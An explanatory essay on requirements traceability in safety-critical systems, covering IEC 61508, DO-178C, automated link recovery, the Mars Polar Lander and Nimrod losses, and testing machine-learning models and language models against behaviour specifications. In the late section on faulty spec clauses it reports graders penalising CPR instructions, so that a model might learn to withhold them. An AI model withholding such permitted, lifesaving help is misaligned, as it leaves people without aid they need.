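Part 3, which covers software, requires developers at every SIL to make software safety requirements traceable to the system's safety requirements. Its tables of techniques recommend forward and backward tracing at SIL 1 and SIL 2, and highly recommend both at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Developers must justify leaving out a highly recommended technique.

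The rigour expected also rises with the SIL. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), quotes an informal scale from the standard. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, developers may rely on judgement, with few or no objective acceptance criteria. At SIL 3, they should, where possible, use objective criteria that give high confidence, such as a checklist that demonstrably covers every system safety requirement. At SIL 4, they should use the highest rigour available, which can mean formal proof.

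The guide also tells assessors to check, at every SIL, that each software safety requirement has a unique identifier and a link to the relevant system requirements. If developers add or change a requirement after finalizing the specification, they must be able to trace it to a change request. If the boiler's makers had followed that last rule when somebody added R4, they would at least know who had asked for the 30 seconds.

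### Two-way tracing in DO-178C

Aircraft software developers trace requirements all the way to test results. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes in DO-178C, each set of links serves a separate purpose. Links from requirements to test cases show whether the tests cover every requirement. Links from test cases to test procedures, the step-by-step instructions for running the tests, show whether engineers wrote a procedure for every case. Links from procedures to results show whether they ran every procedure.

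DO-178B, the version before DO-178C, already included two-way tracing, but in obscure wording, according to the *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) produced for its own engineers. The FAA adds that reviewers always checked both directions in practice. DO-178C made two-way tracing explicit and made trace data a separate item that developers must produce, though they may choose its format.

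DO-178C also changed the definition of a derived requirement, so that a requirement can now count as derived even if it has a parent, provided that it specifies behaviour beyond what the parent requires. Suppose the boiler's makers extend R5 so that the controller also stops the water pump at 7.8 bar. R5 still has R1 as its parent, and the results of all three graph checks don't change. But R1 doesn't cover the pump, and a hot boiler may run dry if its water supply stops. Under DO-178C, the pump rule would need a recorded reason and a safety review, as R3 did.

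The FAA tool also defines *extraneous code* as code that developers cannot trace to a system or software requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) points out that such code counts against the developer even if it works correctly. A trace matrix is a poor way to find extraneous code, because a programmer who adds an unrequested feature is unlikely to enter it in the matrix.

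DO-178C therefore adds *structural coverage analysis*. Engineers run the tests they wrote from the requirements while a tool records which parts of the code run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. If the boiler's controller has the line "if the pressure is high or the sensors disagree, cut the power", level A requires at least three tests, one with neither condition true, one with only the pressure high, and one with only the sensors disagreeing.

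Suppose that a programmer left the controller with a service mode that holds the fuel valves open when a technician enters a passcode. None of the six requirements covers this mode, so no test includes entering the passcode, and that part of the program never runs during testing. The engineers have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test or failed to write down a requirement, or the code may be extraneous and need to be removed. It may also be *deactivated code*, which developers include on purpose for some other configuration and can trace to a requirement.

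*DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* stresses that only tests based on requirements count towards structural coverage. Otherwise the programmer could bring coverage up to 100% by writing a test that types the service code, which would hide the problem. At level A, developers must also look for instructions added by the compiler that correspond to nothing in the source code, and verify them separately.

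Structural coverage would not expose R4, because a test runs R4's code. It could also miss an unrequested action in a line that the tests already run, such as an extra command that resets the alarm whenever the controller reads a sensor. Somebody has to read the code and compare it with the requirements to find such an action.

### Errors that pass every check

A requirement can be linked to a test that doesn't fully check it. Suppose the makers write a new test, T2, and link it to R2, so the program stops reporting R2. In T2, a technician trips the cut-off, waits ten seconds and confirms that the valves are still shut. But R2 requires the valves to stay shut until a person resets them, so a controller that reopened them after a minute would violate R2 but still pass T2.

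Some wrong links are easier for a program to catch. If the makers store pressures and times as separate fields, the program can compare the 8 bar in R1 with the pressure the technician applied in T1. It cannot do this for a requirement such as R2, which contains no number.

Links can also mislead as a group even when each one is correct. Suppose that instead of writing T2, the makers add the rule against a wedged reset button as R7, a child of R2, and write a test for it, which the boiler passes. R2 now has a path to a passed test, and forward coverage rises from 4 out of 6 to 6 out of 7. Yet no one has tested whether the valves stay shut when nobody touches the button. R7 covers one way R2 could fail, so the makers would still need to argue that R2's children together achieve R2.

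The program could be stricter and check that every requirement has a direct test, as well as tests of its children. That would catch this case, but some requirements are too broad to test directly. Assessors therefore read some of the links themselves. The 61508 Association suggests sampling the requirements that most often cause trouble, such as those involving timing, interfaces or complicated logic.

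More basically, the checks work only on recorded links, and many projects have poor records. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) says that a team could in principle build an entire system before working out the links, but advises against it. Teams that inherit old software may have to work out the links afterwards.

### Recovering lost links

*Link recovery* means working out probable trace links from the documents themselves. Researchers have tried to automate it since the 1990s, according to *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (2026). The early methods compared words. In a *vector space model*, a program turns each document into a list of word counts and measures how closely two lists match. In the simplest version, where each word occurs at most once, the score is:

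similarity = words in common ÷ √(words in the first × words in the second)

Without numbers and small words such as "the" and "within", R1 has seven words (shut, fuel, valves, seconds, pressure, reaching, bar). T1, "raise the pressure to 8 bar and time the valves", has five. They share three, so the score is 3 ÷ √35, or about 0.51, and the program would probably propose the correct link.

For R2, the program would rank the wrong test above the right one. A good test might read "let the pressure fall, leave the controls alone for an hour and confirm that the burner stays off". This shares no meaningful words with R2, "keep the valves shut until a person resets them by hand", so it scores zero. T1, the wrong test, scores 0.18 because it shares the word "valves" with R2.

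Later methods try to compare meanings. Latent semantic indexing treats words as related if they tend to occur in the same documents. Neural networks turn whole sentences into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Enhancing Requirements Traceability Link Recovery* (2026), one such method, T-SimCSE, beat older techniques on ten public datasets. It scored higher than more recent methods, including one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, only on some datasets and some measures.

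Comparing code with requirements is harder still, because programmers and requirements engineers use different words. The title of one review of the field, *Natural Language-Programming Language Software Traceability Link Recovery Needs More than Textual Similarity* (2025), sums up the problem. Instead of relying on textual similarity alone, many recent tools use a large language model. Typically, a search program first finds likely links, and the model then classifies each one as real or not.

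Researchers score these tools by two measures:

precision = correct links proposed ÷ all links proposed

recall = correct links proposed ÷ all correct links that exist

A tool can raise its recall by proposing more links, usually at the cost of precision. The F1 score combines the two measures with equal weight, while the F2 score gives more weight to recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

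F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

A tool with 90% precision and 30% recall has the same F1 score, 0.45, as a tool with 30% precision and 90% recall. The second tool has a much higher F2 score, 0.64 compared with 0.35.

Results from 2026 vary widely. *TraceLLM* (2026) tested carefully worded prompts for language models and reports recall of about 60% to 70% and F2 scores of about 0.6 to 0.7. The models outperformed earlier methods but still missed roughly 30% to 40% of links, and the paper concludes that people must check their output.

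*Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (2026) reports weaker results on real industrial documents, whose requirements contain both text and images. The tool found 49 of the 171 true links (29% recall). It proposed about 145 links, of which about 96 were wrong (34% precision). A text-only version did much worse, with an F1 score of 0.11 compared with 0.31 for the version that also used images.

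These figures probably understate what the best models of late 2026 could achieve, since the largest model in the industrial study had about 31 billion parameters. But a stronger model would fix only part of the problem, because the search step dropped many of the true links before they reached the model, especially when the requirement being examined included an image. The data also came from a single system at one organisation, so other companies may see quite different results.

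A company using such a tool on its own documents usually can't calculate recall, because it would need a complete list of the true links. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) lacked such a list when linking a software project's goals to chat discussions about them, so it reported what share of the top five candidates for each goal were correct. A company could estimate recall by having engineers find every link for a small random sample of requirements and calculating what share of those links the tool also found.

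### False links and missed links

Researchers usually treat a missed link as a worse error than a false one. *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) reports F2 for this reason. The assumption makes sense if an engineer reviews everything the tool proposes. Rejecting a false link might take a minute, but to find a missed link, the engineer might have to compare a requirement with every test on file. For 300 tests at half a minute each, that would take two and a half hours.

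Without that review, a false link becomes much worse than a missed one for a safety requirement. If a good test of R2 exists and the tool misses the link, the program reports R2 as uncovered and somebody spends an afternoon finding the test. If no such test exists and the tool links R2 to T1 because both mention valves, the program treats R2 as covered and nobody investigates. An F2 score gives little indication of this second error.

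Recovered links are a particular problem for backward traces. A tool that reads R4 after the fact might well match it to a requirement about reliable start-up because the two sound alike, but the match would not show that anybody had a good reason for the 30 seconds. *ReqToCode* (2026) notes that every recovery method works after the fact, and proposes that developers build the links into the code as they write it.

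The safest approach is to store recovered links as suggestions and exclude them from both coverage ratios until an engineer confirms them. The tool can then propose links freely, which the F2 measure favors, without hiding any gaps.

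## What missing links have cost, and what complete traces gain

Recording trace links takes time, and their benefit is hard to measure because nobody can rerun a project without them. The best-documented case of a lost link is Mars Polar Lander, the spacecraft in Leveson's example. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, lost contact with the spacecraft as it arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999 and appointed a board to find out why. The board attributed the loss to the early engine shutdown that Leveson describes, and found that a sentence that might have prevented the shutdown had not been carried over from one requirements document to the next.

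### How the engines probably stopped

The lander was to descend by parachute and then on 12 small engines. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the software would shut off the engines when the first leg touched down. It had to do this within 50 milliseconds, or the thrust could tip the lander over.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and the jolt could make a sensor briefly signal a touchdown. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing. A false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could not cause two positive readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always did. Between those limits the result depended on timing, and a 16-millisecond signal would cause two positive readings about 60% of the time. After the loss, engineers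 twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a chamber as cold as Mars. The longest signals lasted 26.5 milliseconds in the first test and 25 in the second, and either would have caused an early shutdown.

The software could not shut off the engines until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres. It then checked the sensors and would have ignored any that still signalled a touchdown. The false signals had stopped about a minute earlier, so the sensors passed, but the software had stored the false touchdown and never cleared it. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the engines would then have cut out with the lander falling at 13 metres per second, and it would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. Engineers fixed the error for the 2001 lander by adding one line of code that resets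 the stored value.

### The missing sentence

The system-level requirements did forbid the use of early readings. Broken into separate instructions, they compare with the software requirements as follows:

| System requirement | Instruction | Software requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the sensors 100 times a second | Yes |
| 1 | Start reading before the lander enters the atmosphere, to keep the load on the processor steady | Yes, in other words |
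| 1 | Do not use the readings until 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40) | None |
| 2 | Test each sensor before using it, and ignore any that has failed | Yes |
| 3 | Take two consecutive readings from one sensor as a touchdown | Yes |

Leveson's remark that the lander's software met its requirements is therefore true of the software requirements, but not of the system requirements above them.

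A simple trace matrix could easily have missed this gap. System requirement 1 contained three instructions, and only the last had no counterpart in the software document. If engineers had traced the requirement as a whole, it would have had a link to a software requirement and a path to a passed test, so a program would have reported it as covered. The gap would have appeared as an empty cell only if each instruction had its own row.

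The recorded reason for the instruction to start reading early was that sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on other missions. Reading early was harmless as long as the software ignored those readings, but without the third instruction it exposed the software to the false signals from the legs.

### How testing missed the error

Engineers wrote the software's unit tests from the software requirements, so no unit test covered the missing instruction. Nobody had listed it for system testing either. A test of the legs had shown the false signals on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, engineers went through the touchdown code together without the engineer responsible for the sensors, and they did not consider the false signals.

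In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, a test that might have exposed the error. But the sensors had been miswired because of a mistake in a drawing, so the software received no signal. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but they did not unfold the legs again. Engineers also simulated a sensor stuck on, and the software correctly ignored it. This gave them some confidence in the design, although nobody had tried a signal that came and went.

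JPL had one more chance to find the problem after NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999. It brought together more than 50 senior specialists to work out how the lander might fail, and their analysis included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, described how it had designed and tested the software, and that settled the specialists' concerns. They had traced the hazard only to a description of the software, but they needed the result of a test with a brief false signal.

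An engineer finally found the error by accident during a test of the 2001 lander. He pressed the touchdown simulation button too early and released it, and the engines later shut down prematurely.

### How sure the board was

The lander sent no data during its descent because the project had saved money by leaving out the equipment needed to do so. JPL's board considered 33 ways the mission could have failed and judged seven of them plausible, including a landing on steep ground and a loss of control caused by shifting fuel. It still had "little doubt" that a premature shutdown was the probable cause. Thomas Young, who chaired a separate review of NASA's Mars programme, said in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* that an early shutdown was almost certain if the lander reached powered descent.

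The board counted the missing sentence as a contributor to the problem, but wrote only that the omission "may have led" the designers to make their mistake. Even the full system requirement didn't mention false signals from the legs. A programmer who had read it might still have blocked the shutdown only above 40 metres, as the software did, and thought that was enough. A test written from the sentence could have caught the error, but only if the tester had sent a brief signal above 40 metres and then continued the test down to that altitude.

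The project was also badly overstretched. It had about half the budget of the earlier Mars Pathfinder lander, much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and many key technical areas each depended on one person. The board thought these conditions had led to a breakdown in communication between groups. Such a team might well have dropped the sentence and also missed the error in some other way, so it's hard to say how much of the loss to blame on the missing link.

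### A requirement that outlived its reason

Unlike Mars Polar Lander, which lost a requirement it needed, the first Ariane 5 rocket kept one it did not need. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996, and the official inquiry board found that its guidance units were still running a program for aligning them before launch. On the older Ariane 4, this program let the countdown resume quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and had no use for the program after lift-off, but its designers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

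Ariane 5 also gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. A number in the alignment program became too large for its allotted space, and both guidance units shut down. The inquiry described an orphan requirement much like R4, the boiler's 30-second rule, though it did not use the word "traceability". A backward trace would have led to a reason that applied only to Ariane 4. Somebody would still have had to decide that removing the program was safer than leaving it in.

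### Errors that begin in the requirements

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Robyn Lutz (1993) studied software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classed errors as safety-related if they had potentially significant or catastrophic effects, and counted 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. She traced each one from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made the mistake more likely.

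The largest group of safety-related errors, 52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo, were functions that were present but behaved wrongly. Others were operations that programmers had left out, often checks on whether incoming data were reasonable. The main human cause of both kinds was a failure to recognise or understand requirements, and nearly half of the safety-related errors with that cause involved missing requirements. Errors in how the software interacted with other parts of the system came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams rather than within them. The JPL board later suspected the same problem on Mars Polar Lander, where the people who tested the legs may not have told the software designers what they had seen.

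Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to start in the requirements, while other errors more often start in the design. Some of the missing requirements probably concerned hazards nobody had identified. Tracing could not have revealed those hazards, so her figures overstate what tracing alone could have prevented.

A more recent NASA compilation suggests that omissions still account for a large share of software failures. NASA (2023) reviewed 55 major aerospace software failures and attributed 40% of them, about 22, to missing code. This category combines requirements that developers missed with situations that nobody foresaw.

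Better figures would be hard to get from accident reports. Leveson, comparing several spacecraft accidents, complains that some official reports blamed the software without investigating how it was developed. Investigators cannot discover that a requirement was lost if they don't examine the requirements.

### How good traces are in practice

Evidence suggests that complete traces are not the norm, even where a regulator asks for them, so their value is harder to see. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined the traces in 10 submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices. They found nine widespread problems that made it harder for reviewers to judge a product's safety promptly.

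In *Mind the Gap* (2014), Patrick Rempel and colleagues partly automated the comparison of safety guidelines with project records. Their method maps the links a guideline requires, then looks for them in a project's records. It can detect, for example, that a project lacks a required path from hazards to tests. They applied it to seven safety-critical systems. All seven projects had attempted some tracing, but none fully met the relevant guidelines.

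Both samples are small, and neither study tested whether the products with poor traces were more dangerous. Most of those products may have been safe, and the poor traces may mainly have wasted reviewers' time, but a reviewer could not have told from the traces whether a product was safe.

### An experiment and a correlation

Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed ran the most direct test of whether traces help. In *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability When Evolving and Maintaining a Software System?* (2015), 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, with trace links for half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less. With links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, with 52 participants, reported similar gains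 of 21% in speed and 60% in correct solutions, but the two studies are not independent replications.

The researchers decided which tasks came with links, so careful people choosing to use them could not have produced the effect. The result therefore supports a causal claim, though a fairly narrow one. Participants received links that somebody else had prepared, so the experiment did not measure the effort of creating them or the damage that wrong ones might do. The tasks also involved changes to ordinary software. Finding the code that implements a requirement helps when the requirement changes, but it is a different job from noticing that a safety requirement has no code at all.

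Rempel and Mäder looked at whole projects in *Preventing Defects* (2017). They measured how complete the traces were in 24 medium to large open-source projects, with separate measures for four development activities that use traces, and compared them with the projects' defect rates. For three of the four activities, more complete traces went with fewer defects. They used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, which in simplified form is:

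log(expected defects) = a + b × trace completeness + other factors

A negative b means expected defects fall as traces become more complete. If b were −0.7, going from no traces to complete ones would halve the expected number of defects, since e^−0.7 is about 0.5.

Rempel and Mäder conclude that complete traces reduce defects, but their data are observational. A team that links its requirements carefully probably also reviews its code carefully, and the reviews could account for much of the difference in defects. A regression can adjust for measured factors, such as a project's size, but conscientiousness is very hard to measure. A team that keeps good records may also record more of its defects, which would bias the data in the other direction by making careful projects look worse than they are.

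A trial that assigned full tracing to some teams and not to others could separate these explanations. It would be expensive, and serious accidents are so rare that a trial of any realistic size would almost certainly fail to detect a difference in them. For now, the experiment gives good reason to think that accurate links help people change software correctly. It is plausible that tracing also reduces defects across a whole project, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The argument that it reduces accidents relies on investigations such as the one into Mars Polar Lander.

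### Traces written for the assessor

Critics of traceability often say that teams produce the links late, just before a certifier asks for them. Suppose the boiler's makers fill in their trace matrix the week before the assessor arrives. Nobody has used the links to make a decision, so the makers have missed most of the benefit that Mäder and Egyed measured. They also have a strong incentive to find a parent for R4 and no incentive to ask whether R4 should exist. Filling in the matrix late can still expose gaps if the person doing it is honest and has time to fix them, and later engineers may find the links useful.

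Under safety guidelines, traces serve partly as direct evidence about hazards and partly as a sign that the team followed good practice. That sign becomes unreliable when certifiers reward it, because a team can easily produce traces without following the practice. This also limits how far the 2017 study's findings apply to regulated industries. Open-source developers usually have no certifier to satisfy, so they probably made their links because they expected to use them. Links that a manufacturer adds just before an inspection may have no connection with quality.

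The Nimrod Review (2009), an official British inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, is the best-known account of safety paperwork going wrong in this way. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

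He blamed much of the failure on an assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for some 30 years. People who already believed this treated the safety case as paperwork and box-ticking. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". A program that checked the status of each hazard's entry would have flagged about 70% of them, but it would have found nothing wrong if it had checked only that each entry existed.

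Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He also wanted the people who operate the equipment to take a larger part in writing them, because they are the ones who have to use them.

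## Tracing requirements into a trained model

Every trace link described so far ends in something a person designed, such as a valve, a setting or a line of code. The developers of a trained model choose the data, the structure of the network and the training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights, which may number in the millions or even trillions. No engineer sets a particular weight to meet a particular requirement, so there is no link to trace from a weight back to a requirement.

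### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a small driverless delivery van uses a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians. The safety goal is that the van must not hit anybody. One requirement under that goal, P1, is that the network must miss no more than one in 1,000 pedestrians standing in the van's path 30 metres ahead.

An engineer cannot usefully trace a single weight to a requirement, because the same weight may help a little in recognising adults, children, cyclists and lamp posts. Changing it can alter the results for all of them.

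This makes orphans much harder to find. The boiler's R4 was at least written in a file. If most pedestrians in the van's training pictures were standing on marked crossings, the network may come to depend on the stripes and miss people who cross elsewhere. The van would then follow a rule that nobody wrote or reviewed, and searching the requirements or the code wouldn't find it. Aircraft engineers use structural coverage to find code that doesn't trace to any requirement, but that doesn't help here because a simple image network performs the same multiplications on every picture, so a single test runs all of its code.

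*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on automated driving, argues that this opacity stops engineers from assuring an AI component by examining its structure, as they do with other components. A slight change in the input can also change the output a great deal, so passing a test on one picture is weaker evidence than one might expect about nearly identical pictures.

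The boiler's makers used the cut-off's structure to calculate its failure probability part by part. To support their target of 0.0002 by testing the whole cut-off instead, they would have had to trip it almost 15,000 times without a failure. Nobody can divide a network's miss rate among its weights, so the evidence for P1 has to come from trials of the whole network.

### How many trials P1 needs

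If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To support P1 at 95% confidence, the engineers need enough trials that a detector exactly at the limit would get through without a miss at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p

For p = 0.001, that comes to 2,995 pedestrians in a row without a miss. If the test plan allows one miss from the start, the number rises to about 4,740.

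A detector that meets the requirement can also fail the test. One with a true miss rate of one in 2,000, half the rate P1 allows, would complete 2,995 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. Engineers who want a reasonable chance of passing need either a detector far better than P1 requires or a longer test that allows some misses.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A hundred seconds of video at 30 frames a second gives 3,000 pictures, but they may show the same four people on the same street. The trials also have to resemble the places where the van will drive, and engineers can't check that with a formula.

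A low average miss rate can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose 60 of the 2,995 trials show children at night. No misses in those 60 would support only the claim that the miss rate for that group is below 4.9%, nearly 50 times the limit in P1. To support P1 separately for each combination of adult or child, day or night, and dry or wet weather, the engineers would need eight sets of trials, or 23,960 trials in all.

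### What engineers link instead

Since engineers can't link P1 to the weights, they link it to things around the model that somebody did choose. For the van, the extra requirements might look like this:

| Requirement | Link upward | Link downward |
|---|---|---|
| P2. Include set numbers of children, wheelchair users and partly hidden people in the training data | P1 | Count of labelled pictures in each group |
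| P3. Drive only below 40 km/h, and only by day or on lit streets | Safety goal | Test: take the van outside these conditions and confirm that it stops safely |
| P4. Meet the limit in P1 for every listed group, as well as on average | P1 | Separate trials for each group |
| P5. Log every pedestrian whom the laser sensor detects and the camera misses | Assumption that the trials resemble real streets | Monthly comparison with the tested miss rate |

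An engineer can follow these links in both directions, but some of them are weaker than the boiler's. The boiler's three response times added up to R1. Adding pictures of children makes the network more likely to detect children, but P1 could still fail even if P2 is fully met.

AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is one of several standards and methods for recording how safety requirements trace into a trained model. Engineers use it to build a safety argument about a machine-learning component. They start from the system's safety requirements and derive requirements for the model's performance and robustness, then for the data, including its relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They log their decisions during training and verify the model on data that its developers have not used. At each stage they attach the resulting documents to the safety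 argument as evidence, so the trace runs from a hazard to a dataset and a verification result.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case in which arguments link every claim to evidence, but it sets no particular pass mark. It also calls for *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds that engineers tie to particular claims. P5 could supply one. If the camera started missing five people in 1,000, engineers could use the log to trace the problem to P1 and to the assumption about real streets.

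ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. According to Nolte and colleagues, it requires traceability from vehicle-level safety down to the AI component, but gives no specific method for achieving it. It assumes somebody has already analysed the vehicle's hazards and written the system-level requirements. The van's engineers would therefore have to work out themselves why one miss in 1,000 is good enough. That is difficult because ordinary accuracy scores may count a pedestrian missed at 80 metres the same as one missed at 10.

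The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC published a joint technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing functional safety standards can cover, technology they can cover with extra measures, and technology for which no known measures are enough. Under the report's approach, engineers identify the properties a model needs, such as robustness, and link them to acceptance criteria for the data, the training and the outputs. The report offers only guidance, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements.

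### Testing a language model clause by clause

P1 describes most of what a pedestrian detector has to do. A language model answers almost any request, so its developer may write a *behaviour specification*, a document describing how the model should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, both separate from the companies' safety frameworks.

To test such a document, researchers divide it into clauses and write prompts to which each clause should apply. A grader, usually another language model, then judges each of the model's responses against the relevant clause. The trace links each clause to its prompts and the graded responses, but does not include the model's weights.

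*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google documents, testing 16 models from six developers. GPT-4.1 generated the test prompts, and the researchers kept 20 per statement and checked a small sample by hand. The main measure was how often a developer's model met that developer's own specification, as graded by the same model. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. The Google figure is the hardest to interpret because the rules used for Google came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, a research chatbot. The researchers also chose prompts to draw out both good and bad responses, so these figures don't estimate how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use.

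OpenAI has since released its own tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts for 225 clauses, each prompt with a short note on what compliance means in that case. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87% and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. The highest-scoring model was also the grader, which is a reason for some caution, although people reviewed every prompt and checked the notes against responses they had labelled themselves.

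The calculation for P1 shows how little evidence there is for each clause. If the 596 prompts were a random sample, the 87% would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. But there are fewer than three prompts per clause, and even three passes out of three would rule out only failure rates above 63% at 95% confidence. SpecEval's 20 passes out of 20 would rule out only rates above 14%. Guo and Wolfe call their tests a low-resolution view and say the prompts are simple, everyday ones, with no attempts to trick the model. OpenAI uses other evaluations for particular risks, and these may provide much better evidence for a serious clause.

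A result also needs a link to exactly what the developer tested, since a model's behaviour depends on its instructions and tools as well as its weights. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software and AI systems. By default, none of the platforms recorded a single fingerprint computed from the contents of the weights, instructions and tools together. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents assigned fixed version numbers by default, but referred to those versions by labels that people can later reassign to a different version.

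### When the clause is at fault

A failed test may mean that the model or the clause is wrong. One OpenAI clause told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and a disclaimer about their lack of expertise. Ahmed and colleagues found that graders marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save someone's life. The graders had applied the clause's wording but missed its purpose. A model trained on those grades might learn to withhold CPR instructions.

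In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty clauses on a larger scale. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. One, for example, asked for a paragraph promising a company's board guaranteed savings, with no caveats. They gave the requests to 12 models and measured how much the responses differed. Three of the 12, including OpenAI's o3, then graded the five OpenAI models' responses against the Model Spec. The graders judged that all five models violated the spec on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another.

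The researchers reason that if five quite different responses all break the Spec, there may be no response that satisfies it. This is plausible, and they found contradictions when they read such cases. But the five models came from one developer and could share a fault from training. The graders were also unreliable. Any two agreed about 70% of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

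Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* by checking the text itself. They divided the August 2026 Model Spec into 405 rules. Because there were more than 80,000 possible pairs, they grouped related rules and asked a language model to find conflicts within each group. For every conflict, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied and no response could satisfy both. It proposed 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. In one, a developer's program asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. Testing each rule separately could miss this conflict, because it appears only when a prompt triggers both.

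OpenAI groups its test prompts by tags in the Spec, but the same study found that 126 of the 405 rules had no tag. These included 57 of the 190 rules at the highest level of authority, which neither users nor app developers can override. OpenAI may test some of the untagged rules in other ways, but without a tag, an outsider has no link from the rule to a test. An outsider would also want more than behavioural tests. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* also considers evidence about the developer's processes, and finds significant gaps in what is available.

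### OpenAI's move to five values

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did this because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The company also retired most of its detailed style guidance, on the grounds that style should adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

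Seven months earlier, OpenAI had defended explicit rules in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It argued that a public list of policies lets people tell a fault from an intended behaviour and gives evaluators something to measure against, whereas a model whose only rule was "be helpful and safe" would have to make all the difficult decisions itself. OpenAI also conceded that explicit rules would never capture everything that matters.

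The October version keeps many rules. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users fundamentally unchanged. Individual clauses can therefore still be tested, but the old tests need to be checked to see which still apply. A test of a retired style clause no longer has a parent requirement, so its score doesn't measure compliance. Some expected answers may also need to change. OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one users can explicitly override. If a user tells the model to ignore a side effect, a response that once broke the Spec might now comply with it.

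The reorganisation could improve backward traces from clauses. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it is meant to explain why the model should act as it does. A grader who can trace the clause on imminent harm back to "harm minimisation" has a reason to accept the CPR instructions.

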